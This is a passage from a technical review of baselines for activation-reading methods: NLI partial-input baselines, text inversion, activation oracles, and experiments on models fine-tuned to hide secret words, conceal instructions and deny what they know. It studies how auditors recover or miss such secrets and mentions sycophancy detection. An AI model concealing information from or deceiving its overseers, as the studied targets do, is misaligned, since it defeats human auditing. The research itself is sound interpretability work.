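Balepur and colleagues then investigated how the models could choose the right option without seeing the question. The models could not pick the right letter when all four options were copies of the correct answer, so they had probably not memorized the answer key. In several cases they did worse when they judged each option separately, which suggests that they had been comparing options. The researchers also asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it, which worked about as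 well as choosing directly. On a science dataset, they examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 had guessed an answerable question and then chosen the right option. In 42% of these cases, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original.

A model can score well on a partial input by reconstructing the missing part, without relying on a superficial cue. Text inversion by a verbalizer is similar.

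### A failed baseline does not prove a dataset clean

A partial-input baseline can only detect cues in the part of the input it receives. Feng and colleagues showed this by planting cues in SNLI. In the simpler version, they made three copies of every item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced each copy's premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model receives the same sentence with three different labels and cannot beat chance, but a model that also receives the premise can score 100%.

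A premise-only baseline would catch that trick, so the other version divides the label between the two sentences. Each premise receives one of the code words A, C and E, and each hypothesis one of B, D and F. The label depends on the pair:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
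| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every label appears once in each row and once in each column. A model that sees only A in the premise still has three equally likely labels to choose from, and the same goes for a model that sees only B in the hypothesis. But A and B together always mean entailment. If p and q are the two code words, Y is the label, and all nine pairs are equally common, then

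I(Y; p) = I(Y; q) = 0, but I(Y; p, q) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

which is all the information there is about the label. Both partial-input baselines fail, yet a model with the full input can score 100% by memorizing nine pairs of code words.

Feng and colleagues also found a natural cue of this sort in the original SNLI. A classifier based on BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong. One such item pairs the noun "camera" with the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." The correct label is contradiction. A person could hardly deduce that from the one word, but in the training data, children near a camera are often smiling at it.

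Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, tried to remove artifacts at their source by pairing similar sentences automatically, so that workers only had to label them. This produced another cue that requires both sentences, which was word overlap. In the pairs taken from news text, the two sentences shared 47% of their distinct words when the label was entailment and 22 to 23% otherwise, compared with 24% and 18% when workers wrote the hypotheses. Overlap was therefore a much stronger cue in the automatic pairs, but a hypothesis-only model could not detect it. Models trained on the automatic pairs also generalized no better than models trained on the worker-written pairs.

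For activation-reading methods, this is a reason to give the baseline the prompt and the question together. Separate baselines for each would miss a cue that depends on both. Other cues don't appear in the text at all. Suppose a benchmark compares ten models fine-tuned to keep a secret with ten unmodified ones, on identical prompts. A text baseline can only guess which models have secrets, but a probe could get every case right by detecting fine-tuning, without any information about secrets.

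### A successful baseline does not prove that models use the cue

If a hypothesis-only model scores 70%, a model given both sentences could also get much of its score from the hypothesis alone. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models do this. They chose items whose labels simple models had predicted correctly, in most cases from artifacts, and rewrote the premise to change the label while keeping the hypothesis the same. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks an ox in a green field, contradicts this, and the new premise, in which an ox carries her through the Sahara, entails it.

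RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary data, usually predicted the label that fit the new premise. Its accuracy on the 300 edited SNLI items averaged 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. Accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. On 300 items from a related task, it scored about 75%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input score is a warning that models might ignore the rest of the input, but can't show that they do.

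They edited every item by hand, which limits the scale. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They take an item that the model has labelled entailment or contradiction and replace its premise with a random one from the same dataset. Two random sentences are nearly always unrelated, so a model that uses the premise should switch to neutral. They define the model's attentiveness as the share of answers that change.

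The results varied mostly by dataset. Fine-tuned models scored from 97% to 100% on RTE, a smaller inference dataset. On MultiNLI they scored from 47% to 82%, so they often kept their answer after the premise had become irrelevant. Models trained on SQuAD2.0, a version of SQuAD with some unanswerable questions, scored above 97%. Question-only models had done very well on that dataset, so a partial-input score would have predicted the wrong behaviour. As GPT-3 received more worked examples from MultiNLI, its accuracy rose but its attentiveness fell from 93% to 62%.

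The test would not catch a model that answers "entailment" whenever the sentences share many words, because random pairs share few. Elazar and colleagues dropped SNLI because its captions describe such similar scenes that only 70% of the random pairs they checked were neutral. They also warn against deleting the premise instead, since the model may change its answer only because it has never seen such an input. For the same reason, substituting an activation from another item is a better test of whether a verbalizer uses its activation than leaving the activation out.

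### Baselines for inference and agent failures in 2026

The scores in the studies from 2018 to 2023 are mainly of historical interest because the models are now obsolete. Researchers still use the method, sometimes for training as well as testing. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI, then trained a full-input model with less weight on the examples where the first model was confident. The two models agreed on 45.0% of items, compared with 49.9% when the full-input model was trained in the standard way, and the full-input model's accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. This is weak evidence, partly because the paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another.

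When an AI agent fails at a long, multi-step task, a monitoring system may try to identify the step at which failure became unavoidable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared such systems with rules that always name the first, middle or last step, regardless of what the run contains. On three sets of failed runs by Llama models serving simulated airline and retail customers, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, while picking the step with the most unusual activation was right 31%, 53% and 12%.

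The rule did well because of how the researchers had defined the labels. In most of these failures, the agent gave up while the goal was still within reach, so no step had made failure unavoidable. In those cases, the label marked the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found a step that had put the goal out of reach in only 66. When they scored only failures with such a step, the positional rules fell to near chance. The rules were also much weaker on other sets of runs, where the best of them was right between 5% and 41% of the time.

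Their correction needs only the labels and the length of each run. They choose the best positional rule on a random half of the runs, measure its accuracy A_pos on the other half, and report the lift of a method f:

L = Acc(f) − A_pos

In six of 30 comparisons, the method clearly beat its baseline after correction for multiple testing. All six involved finding the first error in a mathematical solution, where position is little help. On one set of agent failures, published accuracies range from 12.5% to 51.6%. Guessing the first step every time scores 15.9%, which is better than at least one published result.

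A similar check applies to the easier task of detecting whether a run failed at all. A detector based on activations reached an AUROC of 0.787, while counting the steps gave 0.716, and the confidence intervals overlap.

### Why a prompt is not a hypothesis

A hypothesis-only model is not given the premise, which the task is supposed to require. Poliak and colleagues held that in interesting inference the answer must depend on both sentences, so a high score without the premise suggests that the dataset is flawed, or at least that it contains items that test something else.

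The prompt, by contrast, is everything the target model received, so a capable reader should be able to answer many reasonable questions about the activations from the prompt alone. If a text reader gets 95% of the currency questions right, the benchmark is a poor test of activation-reading methods, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the dataset has an artifact or that its designers were careless.

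The closest equivalent of a hypothesis-only model is a predictor that gets the question but neither the prompt nor the activations. A verbalizer takes a question and some activations, so this baseline removes one of its two inputs. A high score means that the wording of the questions gives away the answers. A designer can fix this as Goyal and colleagues did, by using each question with two prompts that call for different answers. This fix doesn't lower a high prompt-only score, because a prompt-only predictor is given the prompt and can use it to choose between the answers. To lower that score, the designer has to make the answer depend on something outside the text, such as the target model's weights.

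## Giving the verbalizer the prompt instead of the activations

Millicent Li and colleagues ran an input-only baseline for verbalizers on the feature-extraction task from the Patchscopes and LatentQA papers. They then checked whether the activations contain enough information about the prompt for a verbalizer to also answer from its text.

### The text baseline on six tasks

The prompts are short fragments of text, such as one containing the words "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". The question for that prompt is an unfinished sentence about the official currency. In each main experiment, Li and colleagues used one model, either Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Ministral-8B-Instruct, as the target model, verbalizer and text reader.

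They tested Patchscopes and a verbalizer tuned on LatentQA, repeating each test with activations from layers 1 to 15 and averaging the scores. The text reader was the unmodified model, given no worked examples. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task | Items | Llama: tuned | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text only | Ministral: tuned | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
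| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Country a dish comes from | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Position an athlete plays | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
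| Average of the six tasks | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes scored lower than the text reader on every task. The tuned verbalizer tied with the text reader on average for Llama and scored seven points lower for Ministral, but it scored higher on some individual tasks. With Llama, it led by seven points on athletes' positions and eight on their sports, both statistically significant. With Ministral, it led by two points on positions, which was also statistically significant. Its three-point lead on dishes amounts to about one item.

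The averages give each task the same weight, so 36 dishes count as much as 1,344 athletes' positions. If every item counts equally instead, the tuned Llama verbalizer leads the text reader by 0.71 to 0.66, so the tie for Llama is partly due to the averaging. For Ministral, the text reader still leads, by 0.69 to 0.66.

Li and colleagues conclude that the task doesn't require privileged information. This conclusion holds despite the exceptions, but the verbalizers may still have got something from the activations that the text reader missed, since two methods with equal scores can solve different items. Li and colleagues tested for significance with McNemar's test, which compares the number of items that only one method solves with the number that only the other solves. They must therefore have had these counts, but they report only which differences were significant.

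### Rebuilding the prompt from the activations

A verbalizer never sees the prompt, so a strong text baseline doesn't by itself establish that the verbalizer could have relied on the text. Li and colleagues tested this by carrying out text inversion in separate steps:

1. They ran the target model on 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text, and saved the activations at layer 15.
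2. They trained another model, the inverter, to write out each passage from its activations.
3. They applied the inverter to activations from the benchmark's prompts, which its training data did not include.
4. They gave the rebuilt text and the question to a language model that received no activations.
5. They scored the answers by the benchmark's usual rule and compared the results with the verbalizer's.

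One inverter received the activations at all positions, as the tuned verbalizer does. It reproduced the prompts almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. Other inverters received only the last token's activation, as Patchscopes does. Of these, T5-Base, a small older model, scored 13 and Llama scored 6. Their reconstructions tended to keep a sentence's structure but change its details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

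The next table gives results for Llama's activations. The unmodified Llama reads the rebuilt text, and T5-Base generates the text from a single activation.

| Task | Tuned verbalizer, layer 15 | Text rebuilt from all positions | Patchscopes, usual scoring | Patchscopes, one attempt at layer 15 | Text rebuilt from one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
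| Dish | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Position | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Sport | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Constellation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

With all positions, the scores are within 0.01 of those from the original prompts, so the inverter lost almost no information needed to answer the questions. An inverter for layer 7 gave nearly the same scores. Li and colleagues state that inversion always does better than verbalization from a single layer, but in their own results, the tuned verbalizer did better on the two athlete tasks, by ten and seven points.

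With one activation, the results depend on how many attempts Patchscopes gets. Under its usual scoring, Patchscopes scored much higher than inversion on both athlete tasks and on constellations, and lower on the other three. When Patchscopes had only one attempt, inversion did far better on every task except constellations, where both scored close to zero.

These results establish that the activations contain the text and that the text is enough for most of the answers. But the evidence is mixed on whether the verbalizers actually recovered the text and answered from it. For the New Zealand prompt, the tuned verbalizer answered that the official currency of New Zealand is the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, which repeats the prompt's words. When the question asked for the "monetary unit" instead, it correctly answered the New Zealand dollar.

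A verbalizer that rebuilt the prompt and answered from it should score about as well as a model given the rebuilt prompt. On constellations, Ministral scored 0.67 from rebuilt text, but the tuned Ministral verbalizer scored only 0.40 from activations at the same layer. The activations contained the text and Ministral knew many of the answers, but the verbalizer did not combine the two. On athletes, the Llama verbalizer did better than the model given the rebuilt prompt. Neither gap is good evidence of privileged information, since fine-tuning may also have changed how the verbalizers answer questions.

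### Inversion as a competing method

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) developed inversion into a method of its own. The inverter receives the last token's activation from a text of up to 64 tokens and rebuilds the text without seeing any question. Qwen3-32B, a separate language model, then uses only the rebuilt text to answer one question about the gist and one about a detail. The same model also judges the answers. The test set has 1,560 texts from sources such as Wikipedia, news and chat logs.

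They compared this with methods that answer directly from the activation, including *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which trains an adapter to translate one model's activations into input vectors for another. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the overall scores were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.03 |
| Activation oracle | 0.42 |
| Inversion, trained only to reconstruct the text | 0.46 |
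| LatentQA-trained verbalizer | 0.48 |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | 0.49 |
| Inversion after preference training, Llama as inverter | 0.61 |
| Inversion after preference training, Qwen3-4B as inverter | 0.62 |

Plain reconstruction beat the activation oracle but not the best direct verbalizers. Preference training produced the large gain. For each activation, Zhao and colleagues sampled eight reconstructions and scored them, mainly by whether Qwen3-32B could answer the questions from them. They then trained the inverter to favour the higher-scoring ones. Further training on only the preferred reconstructions barely helped.

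The comparison somewhat favors inversion, because the model that supplied the inverter's training rewards also graded the test, and the direct verbalizers had no such training. The questions are also about the text itself, so recovering the text is the right way to answer them. The result is therefore not evidence about what else an activation holds. It does show that a text-inversion baseline can be much stronger than the ones in Li and colleagues' experiment, so a verbalizer that beats a weak inverter may still lose to a better one.

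Zhao and colleagues also tested readers with no text and readers with the original text, as lower and upper bounds. On 250 harmful requests, the score for identifying the request's intent was 0.07 with no text, 0.66 for the best direct verbalizer, 0.77 with rebuilt text and 0.99 with the original. On 250 clinical summaries, the reader with the original text always identified the patient's name, while no method that used the activation did so more than 9% of the time. The direct verbalizers invented a name in 87% to 99% of cases, compared with 10% for the trained inverter.

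Giving the reader the original prompt is therefore a stricter test than inversion, at least when the method under study gets a single activation. It also takes far less compute because it needs no training. Inversion is useful for the narrower question of how much of its score a verbalizer could have got from text it can recover.

### Choices that favour one side

Li and colleagues' comparison depends on several choices that have little to do with activations. For example, they use the same model for every role, so the verbalizer is likely to do equally well with the prompt or the activations, even if the activations contain recalled facts. Using a verbalizer from another model family would separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's.

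Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, but its accuracy was zero on currencies and no higher than 0.20 on any task. For a prompt that mentioned paella and the Balearic Islands, it gave Japan as the country of origin. They acknowledge that inadequate training may be the cause, and later work supports this explanation. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B scored 0.44 when it read Llama's activations through the adapter from *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, compared with 0.49 when Llama read its own. It now looks feasible to repeat the text-baseline experiment with a reader that lacks the target's weights.

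The 20-token limit may lower the text reader's scores, because an unmodified chat model may use those tokens on a preamble. Li and colleagues suggest that their text baselines would do better with shorter answers or a higher limit. This is plausible, but they also trained a text reader on LatentQA, with the prompt in place of the activations, which should have taught it to answer briefly. When given the prompts rebuilt from all positions, this trained reader did worse than the unmodified Llama on five of the six tasks, including 0.39 against 0.76 on athletes' sports. Either the training hurt its performance in some other way or long answers were not the main problem.

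That trained text reader is the closest match to the tuned verbalizer, because it learned from the same questions and answers. The verbalizer clearly beats it on both athlete tasks and on products. But for judging a benchmark, the most important baseline is the best available text reader, since an item that any text reader can solve is a poor test of access to activations.

The wording of the question also affects the score. Li and colleagues rephrased each question in four ways that kept its meaning, and the tuned verbalizer's score fell by 4.4 points on average. That drop is more than half the size of its leads on the athlete tasks.

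Averaging over layers made little difference to the tuned verbalizer's scores. At layer 15 alone, they are within 0.02 of the averages on five tasks and lower on dishes. Patchscopes probably does better at particular layers than its average suggests, and a researcher using the method in practice would look for those layers.

Patchscopes benefits greatly from having 32 attempts at each item, one for each of Llama's layers. Its average over the six tasks is 0.38 with all 32 attempts, but only about 0.10 with a single attempt at layer 15. To see what repeated guessing could achieve, Li and colleagues gave a text-only Llama 32 attempts per item on a version of PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people whose attributes the model could not know. It got 19% of favourite sports and 19% of favourite board games right, compared with 24% and 27% for Patchscopes, so much of Patchscopes' apparent success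 there may be lucky guessing.

Patchscopes also gave unstable results. When Li and colleagues reran it with the inputs in sequence instead of spread over several GPUs, its average on the six tasks rose from 0.38 to 0.49. On athletes' sports it reached 0.86, ten points above the text reader. The new average is still well below the text reader's 0.64, but a method whose score can change by 11 points depending on how the inputs are run needs repeated runs before anyone compares it with a baseline.

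Finally, both models have about 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues chose this size to limit the compute needed for training, and they estimate that the experiments took at least 2,996 GPU-hours. The effect of scale is hard to predict. A larger text reader stores more knowledge, which raises the baseline, but a larger verbalizer may also be better at reading activations. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the LatentQA-trained verbalizer scored slightly higher on a 24-billion-parameter model (0.52) than on Llama (0.48).

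### The metric and the number of activations

Work on activation oracles suggests that careless comparisons can also make a verbalizer look worse than it is. Bauer and colleagues used activations from a model's written reasoning to test whether an oracle could detect sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer that the user seems to want. The oracle was biased towards answering "No", so its accuracy was only 0.50, but its AUROC was 0.83. According to their post on the same work, changing "sycophantic" to "somewhat sycophantic" in the question can shift accuracy by 20 percentage points, while AUROC stays fairly stable.

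If a text reader answers "Yes" and "No" more evenly than the oracle does, comparing their accuracy mostly measures that difference. The comparison should therefore use AUROC for both. Bauer and colleagues don't report a text reader's AUROC on these items, so the oracle's 0.83 is not evidence that it found anything a reader of the same reasoning would miss.

They also attribute earlier reports of near-chance performance largely to the bias towards "No", but this does not explain all of the earlier results. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.60 on a sycophancy task, and a preference for one answer can't explain such a low score. The figure is imprecise, though, because their test had only 20 prompts.

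The number of activations matters as well. In another of Bauer and colleagues' tests, the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, i.e. revise its line of reasoning. The text baseline was Qwen3-8B itself, with the same question and the full text. Judges rated the correctness of the oracle's answers out of 5:

| Activations given to the oracle | Mean correctness | Compared with the text baseline |
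|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 1.26 | Below |
| Last 5 tokens | 1.54 | Below |
| Last 20 tokens | 1.94 | Roughly equal |
| Last 50 tokens | 2.10 | Above |

The oracle does worse than the text with one activation and better with fifty, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on how many they used. Bauer and colleagues recommend at least 20 tokens, arguing that the relevant information is spread over many positions. However, using more positions also makes text inversion easier. Li and colleagues' inverters recovered only fragments of the prompt from one activation but almost all of it from the full set. The rise from 1.26 to 2.10 could therefore reflect better access to the model's reasoning, better recovery of the text, or both. The oracle's small lead over the full-text reader is more informative, but even the best score is low.

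The text reader's context also needs to be chosen carefully, because it affects how many cases the reader can answer. On 181 cases of backtracking, Jakkli and colleagues first gave a language model only the tokens whose activations the oracle had received, and it answered none correctly. When they added the user's prompt, it answered 51 correctly. The oracle did better than both readers, but the activations can reflect the reasoning between the prompt and those tokens, which neither reader saw. In a stricter check, they gave a reader all the preceding text and discarded the cases it could answer. The share of cases in which the oracle was both correct and specific fell from about 10% to about 5%, so roughly half of its successes did not require activations.

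The oracle also differs from its baseline in training, because the usual text reader has not been trained to answer questions about a model. Fine-tuning can change an oracle's answers even when it receives no activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle built from Qwen3 what its target was hiding about three topics that are censored in China. On some prompts, the oracle revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because its training had weakened the censorship. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript did about as well as the oracle on most prompts. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

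That check shows what the oracle can answer from its own knowledge, but not how well a model could do if it were trained the same way on the text. Testing that would require training a second model on the oracle's questions and answers, giving it the text up to the activation instead of the activation. Bauer and colleagues mention in a footnote that they tried this once, early in their project, and that the two models performed similarly. They give no figures and write that they are too uncertain about the result to present it as strong evidence.

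The footnote is weak evidence, but the experiment is worth repeating because it would remove the difference in training that makes the other comparisons hard to interpret. If the text-trained model matched the oracle on every task, Bauer and colleagues think the oracle would be no more useful for monitoring than a model that reads the text. They say it could still help a researcher find out whether a particular activation contains some information, or audit a model that differs from the reader.

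## Questions whose answers are only in the target model's weights

To make a prompt-only reader fail, a benchmark designer can fine-tune the target model on facts that exist nowhere else, run it on a prompt that omits them, and then ask about them, as in the florin example. This works only if the prompt doesn't make the answer easy to guess and the verbalizer hasn't learned the same facts.

### Invented people with predictable lives

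Li and colleagues followed this plan in PersonaQA. Each of its invented people has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies and interviews that mention these attributes, ran the models on prompts about the people, and asked verbalizers for the attributes.

In the original version, the attributes fit the name, so an Ahmed Hassan might come from Egypt, eat koshari and drink mint tea. PersonaQA-Shuffled keeps the names but redistributes the attributes, so Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy, eat jollof rice and drink sangria. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, the people and their attributes are made up. The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B.

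| Version and method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: text only | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Original: Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Original: tuned verbalizer | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled: text only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled: Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
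| Shuffled: tuned verbalizer | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Fantasy: all three methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The text reader has never seen the biographies but still gets the country right 36% of the time, because a name is good evidence of where someone comes from. The original version therefore breaks the rule that the prompt must not give the answer away.

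The tuned verbalizer scores twice as high on countries, but the shuffled version suggests that it isn't reading facts the target has learned. If it were, it should have scored about as well on the shuffled countries as on the original ones, provided that the target learned both equally well. Instead, its score fell from 0.72 to 0.03. Li and colleagues also scored its answers about the shuffled people against the original attributes, and more of them matched those than the shuffled attributes. The verbalizer tended to give the country associated with a person's name, even though the target had learned a different one. Its lead over the text reader on the original version may come partly from its training to answer briefly, since the scoring rule penalizes long answers.

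On Fantasy, the text reader fails as intended, but so do both verbalizers. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target had learned the Fantasy facts and that an untrained model could not predict them, so the knowledge was in the target's weights. It may not have been in the activations that the verbalizers received, because a model that reads a person's name doesn't necessarily recall that person's favourite drink. The verbalizers also had to spell out made-up words that they had never encountered. We can't tell from a score of zero which of these problems caused the failure.

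### When the verbalizer knows the facts

Li and colleagues then taught the verbalizer the Fantasy facts. They used a larger version with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute, which gave them enough data to train a linear probe as well. In one experiment, the target had also learned the facts. In another, the target was an ordinary Llama that had never seen them. Averaged over the six attributes, the scores were:

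| Method | Target had learned the facts | Target had not |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Tuned verbalizer | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.25 | not tested |

The verbalizers did no worse when the target lacked the relevant knowledge. Their answers can't have come from the target's knowledge in that case, so their similar scores when the target had the knowledge are not evidence that they read it from the target. Li and colleagues conclude that the answers came from the verbalizers' own knowledge. The verbalizers could have recovered the person's name from the activations and then filled in the attributes from their own training.

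They argue that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero on the ignorant target. This is too strict, because a verbalizer that has learned the ten possible values would be right at least 10% of the time by picking one at random. Guessing may even account for much of the result. The verbalizer could also answer without reading the target by recalling facts from its own fine-tuning, but it had no facts to recall about the 40 held-out people in the test set if that fine-tuning also left them out.

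### Secrets that activation oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues got better results with activation oracles. Each oracle had trained only on the unmodified model's activations, so it had never learned the new facts.

The original PersonaQA-Shuffled dataset isn't public, so they rebuilt it with 100 people and 500 training texts about each. The target model read only "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" from the activations. For the three open-weight models, accuracy was about 14%, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. Accuracy was 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5, where the extra training data made no clear difference.

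They also tested three kinds of models that keep secrets, developed by Cywiński and colleagues:

- In the Taboo task, each of 20 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never says it.
- In the User Gender task, a model answers as though the user were a man, or a woman, and denies knowing which.
- In the Secret Side Constraint task, Llama-3.3-70B follows an instruction hidden in its prompt in an encoded form, and doesn't reveal it.

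For Taboo, the prompt was "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The target gave a harmless reply, and the oracle then named the word in 21% of cases. The best earlier interpretability method, which reads likely next words from the activations, named it in 4%. On the encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. On gender, the oracle scored 97%, where chance is 50%.

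Karvonen and colleagues also compared the oracle with black-box methods, which only prompt the target. The best of these gave the target the start of a user's message, such as "The secret is...", and let it continue. The oracle matched or exceeded the black-box methods on two of the three tasks, which is reasonable for a general-purpose tool asked a single question. On the third task, an auditor would have done better with a black-box method, without using any activations.

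The set-up affects these scores considerably. The researchers wrote two questions for each task and used a validation set to pick the better one. An oracle trained only on LatentQA questions scored 4.4% on Taboo when it received activations from the whole sequence, and 21.6% when it received only the activation at the start of the reply. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an auditor who doesn't already know some secrets would find it hard to make such choices.

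### Why the two sets of results differ

The gap is smaller than "zero against 14%" suggests, because the zeros are for Fantasy, but Karvonen and colleagues used only Shuffled, where Li and colleagues' tuned verbalizer averaged 3.5% over the six attributes. In both versions, verbalizers miss most of what the target has learned.

Broader training probably explains part of the remaining difference. An oracle for Qwen3-8B trained only on LatentQA questions, as Li and colleagues' verbalizer was, did poorly on both PersonaQA and Taboo. Adding yes-or-no classification and context prediction to its training improved its results substantially. This is somewhat surprising, since context prediction trains the oracle to recover text, and the answers aren't in the text. Context prediction may teach the oracle to use activations in general.

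But Karvonen and colleagues also used a different set of people, different targets and a different way of inserting activations, and their scoring accepted some synonyms, such as "hockey" for "ice hockey". No experiment varies these one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

The target's own knowledge also limits the score. Karvonen and colleagues' fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, which is close to chance. For the Llama and Qwen models, the oracle did better on the yes-or-no questions than the target. If a model can produce a fact only in response to one form of question, its activations on a bare name may not contain much information about that fact. The linear probe's 25% in Li and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, though a probe trained on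 160 people gives a weak estimate of what the activations contain.

### One prompt, several targets

A more direct test is to give the same text to several target models with different secrets. A baseline that sees only the text has to give the same answer for all of them, so any difference in a verbalizer's answers must come from the activations.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* contains a test of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned each of four models separately to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", which gave twelve target models. They then used natural-language autoencoders trained on the unmodified models to describe the targets' activations at every token of four prompts that ask for the secret but contain none of the three words. The descriptions named the target's own word 12% to 25% of the time, depending on the model, and another target's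 word at most 2.8% of the time.

This is among the clearest evidence that verbalizers can report something outside the text. It rules out text inversion, and a general tendency to say "moon" would also show up in the descriptions of the "ship" and "snow" models. But the test used only three secret words, and a model fine-tuned on little besides one word may carry an unusually strong trace of it.

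It is worth reporting how often a method names each secret word for models that are hiding a different one, because some words come up much more often than others. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted how often the descriptions of each model mentioned each secret word, and found that false mentions were rare except for "book" and "song". On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models hiding something else. A high hit rate for a model that does hide "book" is therefore weak evidence that the method detected the secret.

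*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* also fixes the text of the model's reply. The targets are copies of Qwen3-8B, each with one of five secret words. When the user asks for a hint, the researchers force every target to give the same neutral reply, such as "I understand," and pass the activations from that reply to an oracle. They fix the reply because a freely written one can give the secret away. When the targets gave real hints, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the word 93% of the time, but a person who read the hints would probably often have guessed it too.

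According to the paper, the oracle still recovered the words well from the neutral replies, at least for targets trained to be cooperative, but the signal was much weaker. The researchers ranked every word in the vocabulary by how strongly a late layer of the oracle pointed to it. After real hints, the median rank of the secret word was between 1 and 3. After the neutral replies, it ranged from 7 for "book" to 5,842 for "leaf". In a separate experiment with a target that had two secret words, the oracles gave each word a probability below about 1% after the neutral replies.

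### Oracles that miss their own target's secret

The main finding of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* concerns an oracle trained on the very model it is meant to audit. One would expect it to be especially good at reading that model. On cooperative targets trained purely on secret-word conversations, the average results were:

| Oracle's training activations came from | Names the exact word | Names it or a close associate |
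|---|---|---|
| The unmodified model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

An oracle's blind spot is specific to the secret word of the model it was trained on. When one target had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on a "leaf" model assigned a probability of 1% to "leaf" and 24% to "moon" after a hint. An oracle trained on a "moon" model gave "moon" less than half the probability that the oracle for the unmodified model did. Plausibly, each oracle learned to ignore its model's secret because the secret was present in all the activations it trained on but was never part of a correct answer.

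The information still seems to reach the oracle. Removing the weights that the oracle's fine-tuning had added to layers 18 to 23 multiplied the probability of each of the five secret words by between 1.5 and 3. A probe on the oracle's internal state also identified the secret word far more often than chance.

The probe is the weaker evidence because its training and test data include activations from the same fine-tuned models, so it could have learned to recognize the individual model instead of the word. The same problem affects the paper's probes on the targets, which were at least 98% accurate even on prompts such as "What is 15 times 27?" The researchers acknowledge this, but they also found that probes trained on one set of fine-tuned models worked well on others with the same secret words, so the targets probably share some trace of each word.

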